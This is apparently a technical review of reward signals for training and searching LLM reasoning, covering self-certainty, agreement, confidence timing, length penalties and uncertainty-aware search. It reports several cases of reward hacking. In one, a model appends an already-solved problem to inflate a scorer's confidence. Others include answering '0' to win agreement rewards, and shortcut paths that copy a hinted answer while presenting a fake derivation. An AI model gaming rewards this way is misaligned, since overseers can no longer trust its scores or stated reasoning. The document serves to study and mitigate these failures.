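| Log probability divided by length | Outputs became too long and accuracy fell |
| Low entropy, 1.5-billion-parameter model | The model wrote the same character whatever the problem |
| Low entropy, 3-billion-parameter model | Accuracy rose at first, then steadily declined |
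| Self-certainty, optimised directly | Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed |
| Self-certainty, measured by a frozen copy of the original model | Accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates |
| Self-certainty, measured by the current model (Intuitor) | Accuracy rose and remained stable |

The first two failures follow from the arithmetic of products and averages. Direct optimisation fails because self-certainty depends on the model's own probabilities, so training can raise it by making every set of next-token probabilities more extreme, even if the text stays the same. Intuitor treats each score as a fixed number and changes only how likely the model is to write each solution.

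When a frozen copy of the model did the scoring, the model learned to add a second, already solved problem after its answer. This raised its score because the copy assigned the added text high self-certainty. Reward hacking therefore occurred even though the scorer had no separate training and used no labels. Zhao and colleagues attribute Intuitor's stability to a scorer that changes along with the model. DeepSeek had similarly complained that a trained scorer would need continual retraining.

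Training a 3-billion-parameter model with Intuitor on MATH problems raised its MATH score from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, compared with 63.6 percent after training with the correct answers. Its score on a set of programming problems rose from 9.3 to 15.3 percent with Intuitor, but fell to 8.5 percent after training with the MATH answers. These tests don't measure whether the reasoning is sound. Intuitor also raised the model's confidence overall, so a confidence threshold that worked for accepting answers before training may be too low afterwards.

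The stable version is also fragile. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same settings to larger models, training collapsed at the start. The 7-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then started an unrelated one. It had done this before training, and training made it worse. This behavior closely resembles the exploit that had worked against the frozen copy, although the scorer was now the current model. A simpler prompt, smaller updates and more samples per problem stopped it. Using the current model as the scorer is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

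Self-certainty may be more useful as preparation for training on answers than as a substitute for it. Averaging the two training signals gave 63.2 percent on MATH, slightly below the result for answers alone. One pass through the problems with Intuitor followed by one with answers gave 67.2 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for two passes with answers. That difference is 14 problems out of 500, so the experiment needs repeating.

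### Rewarding agreement

Agreement among samples can also serve as the reward. In the same experiments, a model rewarded for matching the most common answer scored 63.6 percent on MATH, the same as a model trained with the published answers. But Zhang, Yao and colleagues (June 2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that an obvious way to exploit this reward is to answer "0" to every problem. All the samples then agree and receive the full reward.

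Their alternative, CoVo, is based on how a path approaches its answer. The program samples several paths and collects their different final answers. After each step of a path, it measures the probability the model assigns to each of these answers. Consistency is the share of these points at which the path's own final answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last point at which another answer is more probable, as a fraction of the path. If a path has ten such points, numbered 0 to 9, and another answer is more probable at points 0, 1 and 4, its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4.

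Zhang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to come from paths with high consistency and low volatility. To combine the two measures, they represent each path as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. They add up the arrows for all paths with the same answer, and the reward is the length of the resulting arrow divided by the number of paths. This makes the reward less sensitive to a single odd path. But turning all the arrows by the same angle doesn't change the length of their sum, so volatility lowers the reward only when paths with the same answer differ in it. For example, two such paths that each have a consistency of 0.8 get a reward of 0.8 whether both have a volatility of 0.1 or both have 0.9.

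CoVo's reward doesn't rule out the "0" trick either. If a model favours 0 before it writes the first step and sticks to it, the path has perfect consistency and no volatility. A separate bonus for improbable steps encourages variety and may make this less likely. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2 percent with CoVo, 67.8 percent when rewarded for matching the majority answer and 67.4 percent when rewarded for matching published answers. CoVo's lead over the majority-answer reward amounts to two problems out of 500. In these runs, rewarding the majority answer did not cause the collapse that the "0" example suggests.

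Agreement can also mislead when nobody is exploiting it. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (May 2026), Hu, Dai and colleagues studied agents that look up passages to answer questions. They note that a wrong answer can win the majority if the model has a consistent bias or the search returns misleading passages. Their method groups sampled answers by meaning and gives each group a weight of m × e^r, where m is the group's share of the samples and r is the average support that the retrieved passages give its answer, scored from 0 to 1 by a separate language model. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

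From this formula, a minority answer overtakes the majority only if its support exceeds the majority's by more than

log( m_majority / m_minority )

If five of eight samples are wrong and three are right, the right answer's support must be more than 0.51 higher than the wrong answer's for it to win. If six are wrong and two are right, the gap must be more than 1.10, which is impossible because support can't exceed 1. The correction can therefore reverse a narrow majority but not one of three to one. It also helps mainly against the model's own bias, because misleading passages are likely to support the wrong answer.

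With a 4-billion-parameter model, removing the correction lowered the full method's average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 36.0 to 34.7 percent. Rewarding agreement alone gave 35.3 percent, and training with known answers gave 37.1 percent. Hu and colleagues also reward each lookup for making the path's own final answer more probable. As with SMART, a path to a wrong answer can earn this part of the reward too.

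### Certainty that comes too early

In September 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, examined when a model becomes sure of its answer. They wanted to detect shortcuts, meaning paths that take the answer from a hint or exploit a faulty check and then present a plausible derivation. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- They told the model that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular number, which was the right one.
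- They trained the model on problems whose question number was the answer.
- They trained it with a faulty check that accepted any answer divisible by 5, as well as the right one.

With the hints, a path counted as a shortcut if the model got the answer right with the hint and wrong without it. With the faulty check, a path counted as one if its answer passed only because of the fault.

At the end of each reasoning step, the program interrupts the model, makes it begin its final answer, and measures the entropy of the next token. Low entropy means the model has already settled on an answer. Shortcut paths typically had low entropy from early on, while entropy in other paths fell gradually. The table shows how well three confidence measures separated the two groups in mathematics for a 3-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut path has higher overall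 confidence than a randomly chosen faithful path, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure of confidence | Professor's hint | Answer as question number | Faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the interrupted answer | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Agreement among eight interrupted answers | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Agreement worked about as well as entropy but took roughly ten times as long. Stated confidence, which MASTER uses, was useless or worse in two of the three cases. The entropy measure was weaker for programming questions, at 0.64 to 0.77, perhaps because those answers are longer and their first token reveals less.

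GPT-4o was clearly worse than the entropy measure at identifying these shortcuts in mathematics from the written reasoning. Two reward models also accepted many shortcut paths that reached the right answer. Attaching a warning to the paths that the entropy measure flagged made the reward models favour faithful paths more often, without lowering the accuracy of the answers they accepted.

Problem difficulty doesn't easily explain the results with hints. By definition, the shortcut paths came from problems the model got wrong without help, so one would expect it to be less confident at the start, not more. However, the experiments used models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the researchers planted every hint and fault themselves. Shortcuts a model finds on its own, such as miracle steps, may look different.

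These results seem to contradict *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, where moving towards the final answer early was a sign that it was right, but the two studies made different comparisons. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, and a model may settle early on a right answer because the problem is easy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose difficult problems and compared shortcuts with faithful reasoning. An answer the model is certain of early can therefore be more likely to be right but less likely to have a genuine derivation. A reward like CoVo's, which is highest when a path favours its own answer from the first step, could help a search find right answers while steering it towards false positives.

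## Choosing the shorter path, 2024 to 2026

A path's length is easier to measure than the model's confidence in it. One argument for preferring short paths is that every step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is about 90 percent for a five-step path (0.98⁵) and about 45 percent for a forty-step path (0.98⁴⁰).

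The argument depends on the short path's steps being no harder than the long path's. If each of the five steps combines eight small ones, it is sound with probability 0.98⁸, or 85 percent. All five are then sound with probability 45 percent, the same as for the forty-step path. A short path is better when the long one contains detours, but not when the extra steps are checks that catch earlier mistakes. A bias towards short outputs had already done harm in translation, where exact search often returned an empty output, and Snell and colleagues' PRM had favoured some solutions of one or two steps.

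### Counting the steps that remain

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, made the distance to the answer part of the value that guides a tree search. A path starts with a value of 0, and each step changes the value from v to

v′ = max( v + (1 − v)(1 − 2r) / (m + 1), 0 )

Here r is the probability that the step is wrong, and m is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the right answer. In the paper's example, two correct steps of a three-step solution have brought the value to 0.67. A correct third step has r = 0 and m = 0, so it adds the remaining 0.33, bringing the value to 1. If the third step contains a calculation error, r is 1, and m is 1 because one more step could correct it, so the value falls by 0.33/2, to 0.50.

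When all K steps of a path are correct, each adds 1/K to the path's value. The value after the first step is therefore 0.5 for a two-step solution and 0.1 for a ten-step solution, so the search gives priority to the branch closer to finishing.

Zhang and colleagues generated training values by searching on problems with known answers. They gave steps hard labels, which count a step as good if at least one continuation from it succeeds, and took m from the shortest successful path in the tree. They then trained a value model to predict v, so that later searches did not need the answer. Those searches stop and return a path as soon as its predicted value reaches 0.9.

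A one-step guess that happens to be right has r = 0 and m = 0, so its training value is 1. A sound first step with four steps to go gets 0.2. If one continuation of that step jumps straight to the right answer, m drops from 4 to 1 and the step's value rises to 0.5, although the step hasn't changed. In the garden example, A, B and C each have one step left, so all three get 0.5. This value is fairer to C than the average result of its rollouts, but it doesn't reveal the problem with B.

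On MATH, the search reached 48.5 percent after several rounds of training, compared with 42.5 percent for majority voting with the same number of tokens. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the distance term contributed.

### Stopping when the first samples finish

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, tested length on its own. They had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then compared the shortest answer, the longest answer and a random one. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

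| Model | Longest | Random | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super, 49B | 28.9% | 47.7% | 63.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 37.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| QwQ, 32B | 56.7% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, 670B | 58.9% | 78.2% | 83.3% |

Choosing the longest path makes every model perform much worse. The benefit of choosing the shortest varies more between models, and for QwQ it is two problems out of 90.

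A rule called short-m@k starts k samples in parallel, stops the rest once m have finished, and takes a majority vote among those m, with ties going to the shortest. With m = 1, the rule beat ordinary majority voting at small budgets and used up to 40 percent fewer tokens for the same accuracy. With more samples, majority voting overtook it for three of the four models, and QwQ's accuracy under the rule fell slightly as k grew. With m = 3, the rule beat majority voting at every compute budget on the mathematics problems and took up to 33 percent less time. For the largest model, the lead was about 4 points at 100,000 tokens per problem.

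Hassid and colleagues suspected that long paths contain more abandoned attempts, so they counted words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively".

| Model | Such words per correct path | Such words per incorrect path |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super | 106 | 269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 95 | 352 |
| QwQ | 182 | 269 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 188 | 323 |

Longer texts tend to contain more of these words, and "but" often has nothing to do with backtracking. However, when Hassid and colleagues compared paths of similar length, the correct ones still usually had fewer of these words, except for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on mathematics.

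Comparing answers to the same question matters because difficulty affects both length and accuracy. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers on MATH averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519, but these averages mix easy questions with hard ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) attributes the greater length of wrong answers to harder questions that need more steps. Hassid and colleagues' models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of questions as on the easiest third.

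The pattern disappeared on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. There, correct paths were slightly longer than incorrect ones for three models and equally long for the fourth. This may be because the models were guessing. If a model thinks for a long time and then picks an option at random, its right and wrong answers come from similarly long paths.

### A guess is also short

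*Learning from Contrasts* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) uses length to choose among the paths found by MCTS. For each training problem, it takes the shortest path with the right final answer. If several are equally short, it takes the one with the highest value, meaning the highest success rate at any of its nodes. Every path with the right answer ends in a node with a success rate of 1, so if that node counts, the paths remain tied.

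A stronger language model, GPT-5 mini, compares the chosen path with other paths, including wrong ones that the search visited often, and writes a new solution that follows the chosen path's strategy. If the final answer is right, the program adds the new solution, rather than the path itself, to the training data. Training on 30,000 of these solutions gave an average accuracy of 50.4 percent on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 48.3 percent for 590,000 ordinary solutions with right answers. GPT-5 mini may account for much of this gain, and it may also repair some unsound paths as it rewrites them.

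Without such a rewrite, choosing the shortest correct answer can mean choosing a lucky guess. Suppose a model answers a four-option question 100 times, and 8 of the samples are one-step random guesses while the rest take more than one step. The chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90 percent, and whenever that happens, the shortest correct path is a guess.

Suppose also that 46 of the samples take five steps and are right 80 percent of the time, while the other 46 take twenty steps and are right 40 percent of the time. The short samples, meaning the guesses and five-step paths together, are then right 72 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the long paths. Guesses make up only about 3.5 percent of the right answers, yet choosing the shortest right answer selects a guess nine times out of ten.

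Length is informative across the whole set of samples, but choosing the shortest path picks out the few for which length is misleading, and does so more often in larger searches. The same happens with a flawed grader when the highest-scoring path is chosen. If each sample has an 8 percent chance of being a guess, the shortest correct path is a guess 18 percent of the time with 10 samples, 87 percent with 100, and almost always with 1,000.

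When the answer is unknown, the short-m@k rule has the same problem. If all 100 samples in this example ran in parallel, the guesses would finish first, and the returned answer would be right only 25 percent of the time, whether m was 1 or 3. The results of Hassid and colleagues don't contradict this, because one-step guesses must have been rare in their experiments. They ran at most ten samples under the rule, and even the shortest of 20 answers to a GPQA question averaged between 2,790 and 8,116 tokens of reasoning, depending on the model.

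### A best length in between

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When More is Less* that accuracy first rises with reasoning length and then falls. They report that the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with the model's ability.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a problem takes 20 elementary operations, and a step that combines s of them is sound with probability 0.98 × e^(−0.005s²). The first factor accounts for the risk of a slip in any step, and the second for the difficulty of doing several operations at once.

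| Number of steps | Operations per step | All steps sound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 35% |
| 5 | 4 | 61% |
| 10 | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 1 | 60% |

The best number of steps is 10. It doubles to 20 for a problem with 40 operations, and halves to 5 for a model that handles large steps better, with 0.005 reduced to a quarter of its value. But if a stronger model instead makes only a quarter as many slips, the best number rises to 20, so greater ability doesn't necessarily mean shorter paths.

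Other experiments support the general pattern. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaks at a certain reasoning length across various models and tasks. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length for a 7-billion-parameter model rose steadily from grade-school problems through the five levels of MATH, and more powerful models settled on shorter reasoning. Five training algorithms led to similar lengths for the same model and task.

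*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that answers varied more between samples as reasoning got longer. The accuracy of single samples sometimes stopped rising or fell, but the most common answer kept getting more accurate. A user who takes one sample may therefore want shorter reasoning than a user who takes the most common answer from many.

### What length penalties do in training

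Training with a length penalty makes short paths more common. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual reward as 1 − γ × length for a right answer, where γ is small, and 0 for a wrong one. It reports that simply adding such a penalty often lowers accuracy.

A small γ gives less protection than it seems to, because γ cancels when training divides by the standard deviation. If three correct paths have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 for any positive γ. On a problem that the model always gets right, training therefore favours paths based only on their length.

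*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) subtracted 0.005 from a 1-billion-parameter model's reward for each token, whether or not its answer was right. The average reward in the last column can be calculated from the accuracy and length on GSM8K.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

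Accuracy fell by 18.3 percentage points, or a third, but the reward rose because saving 49 tokens increased it as much as a 24.5-point gain in accuracy would have.

One remedy is to apply the length term only to correct answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that this gave higher accuracy and shorter outputs than applying it to all answers. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy by giving correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity and varying the weight of a length term for wrong ones. The table shows results on MATH after 1,200 training steps with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

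| Weight of the length term for wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term for wrong answers makes collapse inevitable, and that leaving it out is not enough to prevent it. The evidence for inevitability is thin, since all three runs with the term collapsed but so did one of the two without it. Their explanation also assumes that long wrong answers lose more reward than short ones, but under the formula they print for these runs, short ones lose more. The claim that leaving the term out is not enough is better supported, because one run collapsed without it. Their method compares each answer's length with a moving average for right answers, and reduces the pressure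 to be short when accuracy drops. It cut the number of tokens by 62 percent with accuracy close to the original model's.

The brevity bonus also makes guessing more attractive. On a four-option question, a guess with almost no reasoning earns up to 1.3 a quarter of the time, or up to 0.325 on average. A path that uses the full token limit earns no bonus, so it has to be right more than 32.5 percent of the time to do better, compared with 25 percent if there were no bonus.

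Some methods set a target length instead. According to *SmartThinker* (2026), *ShorterBetter* (2025) uses the length of the shortest correct path. When no sample is correct, it uses the average length. Using the length of the shortest wrong answer in those cases made training collapse within 100 steps, even though the reward still included correctness. *SmartThinker* fits bell curves to the lengths of all samples and of the correct ones, then sets the target at the length with the highest estimated accuracy. This is meant to reduce the influence of a single lucky guess.

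*ExpThink* (2026) uses the shortest correct path found so far in training. Over about 55 steps, this record fell from roughly 5,500 to 1,000 tokens per problem, while the average length fell only from 8,000 to 6,300. The paper cites this gap as evidence that the model can solve problems far more concisely than it usually does. But the record can only fall as samples accumulate, and a single lucky guess can lower it permanently.

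*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that generates queries, points out another weakness of exact targets, which is that a model rewarded for reaching a set number of tokens can do so by repeating itself. It also notes that a short path may mean the task was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using its input. It therefore recommends treating length as an upper limit and giving no credit for brevity unless the query remains good.

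### Rewarding a longer error-free beginning

In September 2026, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, proposed a reward that can make paths longer. Their method, Cliff, has a teacher model find the first mistake in each wrong path. Training then treats the part before the mistake more favourably than the rest. If A_right and A_wrong are the ordinary advantages of right and wrong paths, the advantage of each token is

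- in a right path: A_right − b
- in a wrong path, before the first mistake: λ · A_right − b
- in a wrong path, from the mistake on: A_wrong − b

The constant λ sets the credit for the tokens before a mistake, and subtracting b brings the average advantage over all tokens to zero. Suppose half of the paths are right, all are equally long, and the wrong ones go wrong halfway through. Then A_right is 1 and A_wrong is −1. With λ = 0, b is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.75 for tokens in a right path, −0.25 for tokens before a mistake, and −1.25 for tokens after it. With λ = 1, b is 0.5, and the advantages are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Tokens before a mistake then have the same advantage as tokens in a right path, so a model can gain by padding the beginning with harmless statements.

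Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule out such padding:

1. A right path always has a higher total advantage than a wrong one. It is enough that λ is less than the average length of right paths divided by the maximum length, which was about 0.3 in their experiments.
2. A wrong path can't raise its total by lengthening its error-free beginning. This requires λ ≤ b / A_right. They measured b at about 0.05, so λ has to be close to zero, and they set it to 0.

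They acknowledge that the second condition is stricter than necessary, because a longer beginning is good if it makes real progress. Only the teacher's judgement can distinguish such progress from padding.

They also worked out when training makes paths longer. The ordinary outcome reward lengthens paths only if correct paths are longer on average than incorrect ones. In the example where half the paths are correct and mistakes occur halfway through, Cliff with λ = 0 lengthens paths whenever correct ones are more than half as long as incorrect ones, and with λ = 1 it always does. If correct paths average 700 tokens and incorrect ones 1,000, the outcome reward pushes towards shorter paths and Cliff towards longer ones, although neither has an explicit term for length.

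| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy in mathematics | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Compared with the outcome reward, Cliff with λ = 0 lengthened paths by 18 percent and raised accuracy by four points. Raising λ to 1 added another 453 tokens and lowered accuracy, as expected from the padding argument, though accuracy stayed higher than with the outcome reward. Cliff treats a path that reaches the maximum length as entirely wrong, because a path that rambles without an error until it runs out of space has a very long error-free beginning.

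The teacher can also catch some false positives. In one problem, a model had to count the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits. It made four wrong counts, two of them 25 too high and two 25 too low, so its total of 450 was still correct. The answer check accepted this solution, but the teacher rejected it. The teacher is instructed to reject a right answer only for an undeniable error, so subtler flaws may still pass.

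## Allowing for errors in the reward during search, 2025 to 2026

Confidence and path length can replace a trained scorer, but each introduces its own errors. Other groups kept the scorer and tried to limit the damage from its errors. Some changed how the search uses the scores, and others tried to correct the scores.

### Choosing less strictly by score

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Their main remedy is soft best-of-n. The program draws n samples but picks among them at random, choosing sample i with probability

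e^(λrᵢ) / Σ e^(λrⱼ)

where r is a sample's score and λ sets how strictly the choice follows the scores. With λ = 0 all samples are equally likely, and with a very large λ the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n.

The earlier rise-and-fall example shows why an intermediate value can be best. Of 100 samples, 20 are sound and score 0.8, one is wrong but scores 1, and 79 are wrong and score 0.

| λ | Sound path chosen | High-scoring wrong path chosen | Low-scoring wrong path chosen |
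|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 2 | 53% | 4% | 43% |
| 6 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 27% | 73% | almost 0% |

Best-of-100 would always return the wrong path from this set. With λ = 6, the twenty sound paths together outweigh the wrong path, which scores only slightly higher than they do. The result is no better than the 83 percent that best-of-14 reached in the original example, so soft selection avoids the harm from extra samples here but doesn't benefit from them.

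In general, raising λ helps as long as higher scores go with higher true rewards among the samples the rule is likely to pick. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar rules, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stricter or reverses exactly once. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad, because in the earlier variant where a few sound paths outscored every wrong one, the chance of a sound choice rose, fell and rose again. For best-of-n, the average does have a single peak if the true reward rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it.

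Their tuning program, HedgeTune, solves for the turning point, the strictness at which the average true reward stops rising. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, and it first converts the proxy scores to ranks. The true scores can come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use, because the calibration happens only once. If they come from an answer check, HedgeTune counts the check's false positives as successes.

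In a constructed test, the proxy equalled the true reward except among the top-scoring 5 percent of 60,000 responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true rewards. From about 50 samples on, tuned soft selection earned about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n. In a second test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on the preferences of an established reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done, and used general instructions as prompts rather than mathematics problems. A suitable λ again kept the true reward near its peak as n grew. When favoring higher proxy scores always lowered the true reward, the best λ was 0, which ignores the proxy.

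### Lowering the score of unfamiliar outputs

Soft selection discounts every high score, even when there is no reason to doubt it. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers a score only to the extent that the output is unusual. It reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning program for reaching situations it predicts badly.

A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations at one layer. It trains on ordinary solutions that the language model writes to GSM8K training problems, without quality labels. The predictor copies the activations well for familiar text and badly for unusual text, so its squared error α measures unfamiliarity. The program returns the path with the highest r̂ − λα, where λ is now the weight of the penalty.

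The table gives accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model, first at the best N and then at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning problems outside mathematics.

| Path chosen by | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
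| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline and raises the peak. On the other two datasets, using the penalty alone to pick the most typical text works better than combining it with the reward model.

The kind of unfamiliarity being measured affects accuracy. When the predictor copied the activations of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent. Larger predictors copied the reward model's activations more accurately but did slightly worse than small ones (78 to 80 percent versus 81 to 82). The paper's explanation is that larger predictors also copy the activations well on unusual text, so they no longer single it out.

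Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the penalty moved a wrong solution from first to 996th among 1,000 candidates, and the paper suggests that the predictor reacted to a missing answer format. A sound solution with an unusual layout could receive the same penalty. Path B in the garden example would avoid the penalty because adding up four sides is familiar text.

### Uncertain scores inside a tree search

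Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, measure a PRM's uncertainty by scoring the same partial path several times, each time switching off a different random 7 to 10 percent of the network's units (Monte Carlo dropout). The idea is that different versions of a scorer that all fit the same training data should agree about paths that resemble those data and may disagree about others.

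In one beam search on a MATH problem, the PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. The variance of the scores was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one (standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.03).

This information can lead to opposite decisions. A pessimistic rule subtracts one standard deviation from each score, giving 0.67 for the wrong step and 0.73 for the correct one, so it picks the correct step. An optimistic rule adds one standard deviation, giving 1.03 and 0.79, and picks the wrong step by a wider margin. Optimism makes sense when the search will evaluate the step further before committing to it, as with the bonus for rarely tried steps in MCTS, but it is a poor rule for a final choice.

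Research on planning with learned models of an environment has produced both searches that favor uncertain states and searches that avoid them. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) adds a bonus based on the variance of each value estimate, so that the search explores where the model's estimates are uncertain. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023) guides the search away from states where the model's predictions are unreliable, while ensuring that it still explores every node as the number of iterations grows.

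### What the error bounds prove

Song and colleagues support their method with two bounds for a search that takes T steps and keeps one candidate at each. With probability ε, the candidates at a step include one unlike the PRM's training data.

The first bound is for a search that trusts a single score. Suppose that an unfamiliar candidate causes a wrong choice with probability at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers the final chance of success by at least Δ. The expected loss is then at least

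T · ε · ρ · Δ

With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.25 and Δ = 0.1, ten steps lower the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points, and twenty steps by at least 10. The loss grows in proportion to T because the assumptions give every step the same chance of the same minimum loss. It can't keep growing indefinitely, since the chance of success can't fall below zero.

In the second bound, the search scores each candidate K_t times at step t and picks the candidate with the highest value of

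average score + √( 2 ln t / K_t )

If K_t grows in proportion to t, the expected loss grows no faster than ε√(T ln T), which is slower than T. Song and colleagues conclude that accounting for uncertainty makes errors accumulate sublinearly rather than linearly.

The proof doesn't support that conclusion. In MCTS, the bonus differs between steps because the search has tried some more often than others. Here it depends only on the step number and the number of scorings, which are the same for every candidate. The rule therefore always picks the candidate with the highest average score, as it would without the bonus, and doesn't account for how much the scores vary. With seven scorings at the third step and the weight that Song and colleagues give the bonus in practice, it adds 0.17 to both scores in their example, and the wrong step still scores higher, by 1.02 to 0.93.

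Any improvement must therefore come from averaging. The proof assumes that a candidate's score, averaged over all versions of the scorer, equals its true reward. If so, enough scorings will always reveal the best step. But if every version overrates a faulty step by 0.2, so does the average, however many scorings the program takes. The first bound doesn't use this assumption, so the difference between the bounds doesn't measure how much uncertainty estimates contribute.

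The second bound is also very loose for solutions of ordinary length. With K_t = t and ε = 0.2, its main term allows a loss of 2.8 over ten steps, although a probability can't fall by more than 1.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) starts from an explicit model of how a step scorer can be wrong and proves that a search can limit the build-up of errors over long outputs by occasionally erasing some of the text generated so far.

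### What the search gained in practice

The program that Song and colleagues tested differs from the rule in their proof. It scores every candidate seven times and separates those with consistent scores from those with variable ones. It then scores a variable candidate more times if its average plus the bonus is close to the best average among the consistent candidates. Because the program adds the bonus only to the variable candidates' averages, the bonus does affect which of them are scored again here.

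The program then divides the next continuations among the candidates in proportion to e^(average/0.2). If rescoring left the averages in the example at 0.85 and 0.76, the wrong step would get 61 percent of the continuations allotted to these two, and the correct step 39 percent. The variance has no direct effect on this division. The search can still recover because the correct step remains a candidate, whereas a beam search that kept only one candidate would drop it.

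In a second version, a small trained controller adjusts the thresholds and budgets at each step. The accuracies in the table are averages over 15 pairings of a language model with a PRM and over budgets from 4 to 256 paths. DORA is an existing method that divides its budget among distinct lines of reasoning.

| Method | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
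| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| Uncertainty-aware search, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Uncertainty-aware search, trained controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text reports 73.7 percent for the last method on MATH, but its detailed results average 72.4 percent, a gain of 3.6 points over DORA instead of the stated 4.9. The comparison accounts for the compute used in repeated scoring. Writing a step took about as long as 18 scorings, so seven scorings took less than half as long as writing a step.

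Removing uncertainty estimation from the version with fixed settings lowered accuracy on MATH by 2.1 to 6.8 points in three pairings. This test used one score instead of several, so it removed both the averaging and the variance. Testing a version that averaged seven scores for every candidate but ignored the variance would show how much of the gain comes from knowing which scores are uncertain.

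### Errors that uncertainty estimates miss

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, a similarly named 2026 workshop paper, reports a negative result. Its researchers trained a separate model, rather than using dropout, to predict when a PRM's scores are unreliable, and the search created more branches where the predicted uncertainty was high. The uncertainty model did well on new data of the kind it was trained on, but the search only matched beam search with ordinary instruction-trained models. With models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the search did worse as the compute budget grew.

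The proposed explanation is that search leads to text unlike the training data of both models, so the error predictor can fail in the same places as the scorer it is supposed to check. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they estimate uncertainty and use it in different ways. But the gains from dropout may not extend to other methods of allowing for errors in the reward.

Dropout has a related limit. Suppose that the errors of K versions of a scorer each have variance σ², and that the correlation between any two is c. The variance of the average error is

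σ² · ( c + (1 − c)/K )

With σ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.1 with one scoring to 0.076 with seven, and more scorings cannot bring it below 0.071. The spread of the scores reflects only the part of the error that differs between versions. If all versions learned to overrate a step from the same labels, their scores for it are high and consistent, as they are for a sound step. A PRM trained on rollouts can overrate path B in this way.

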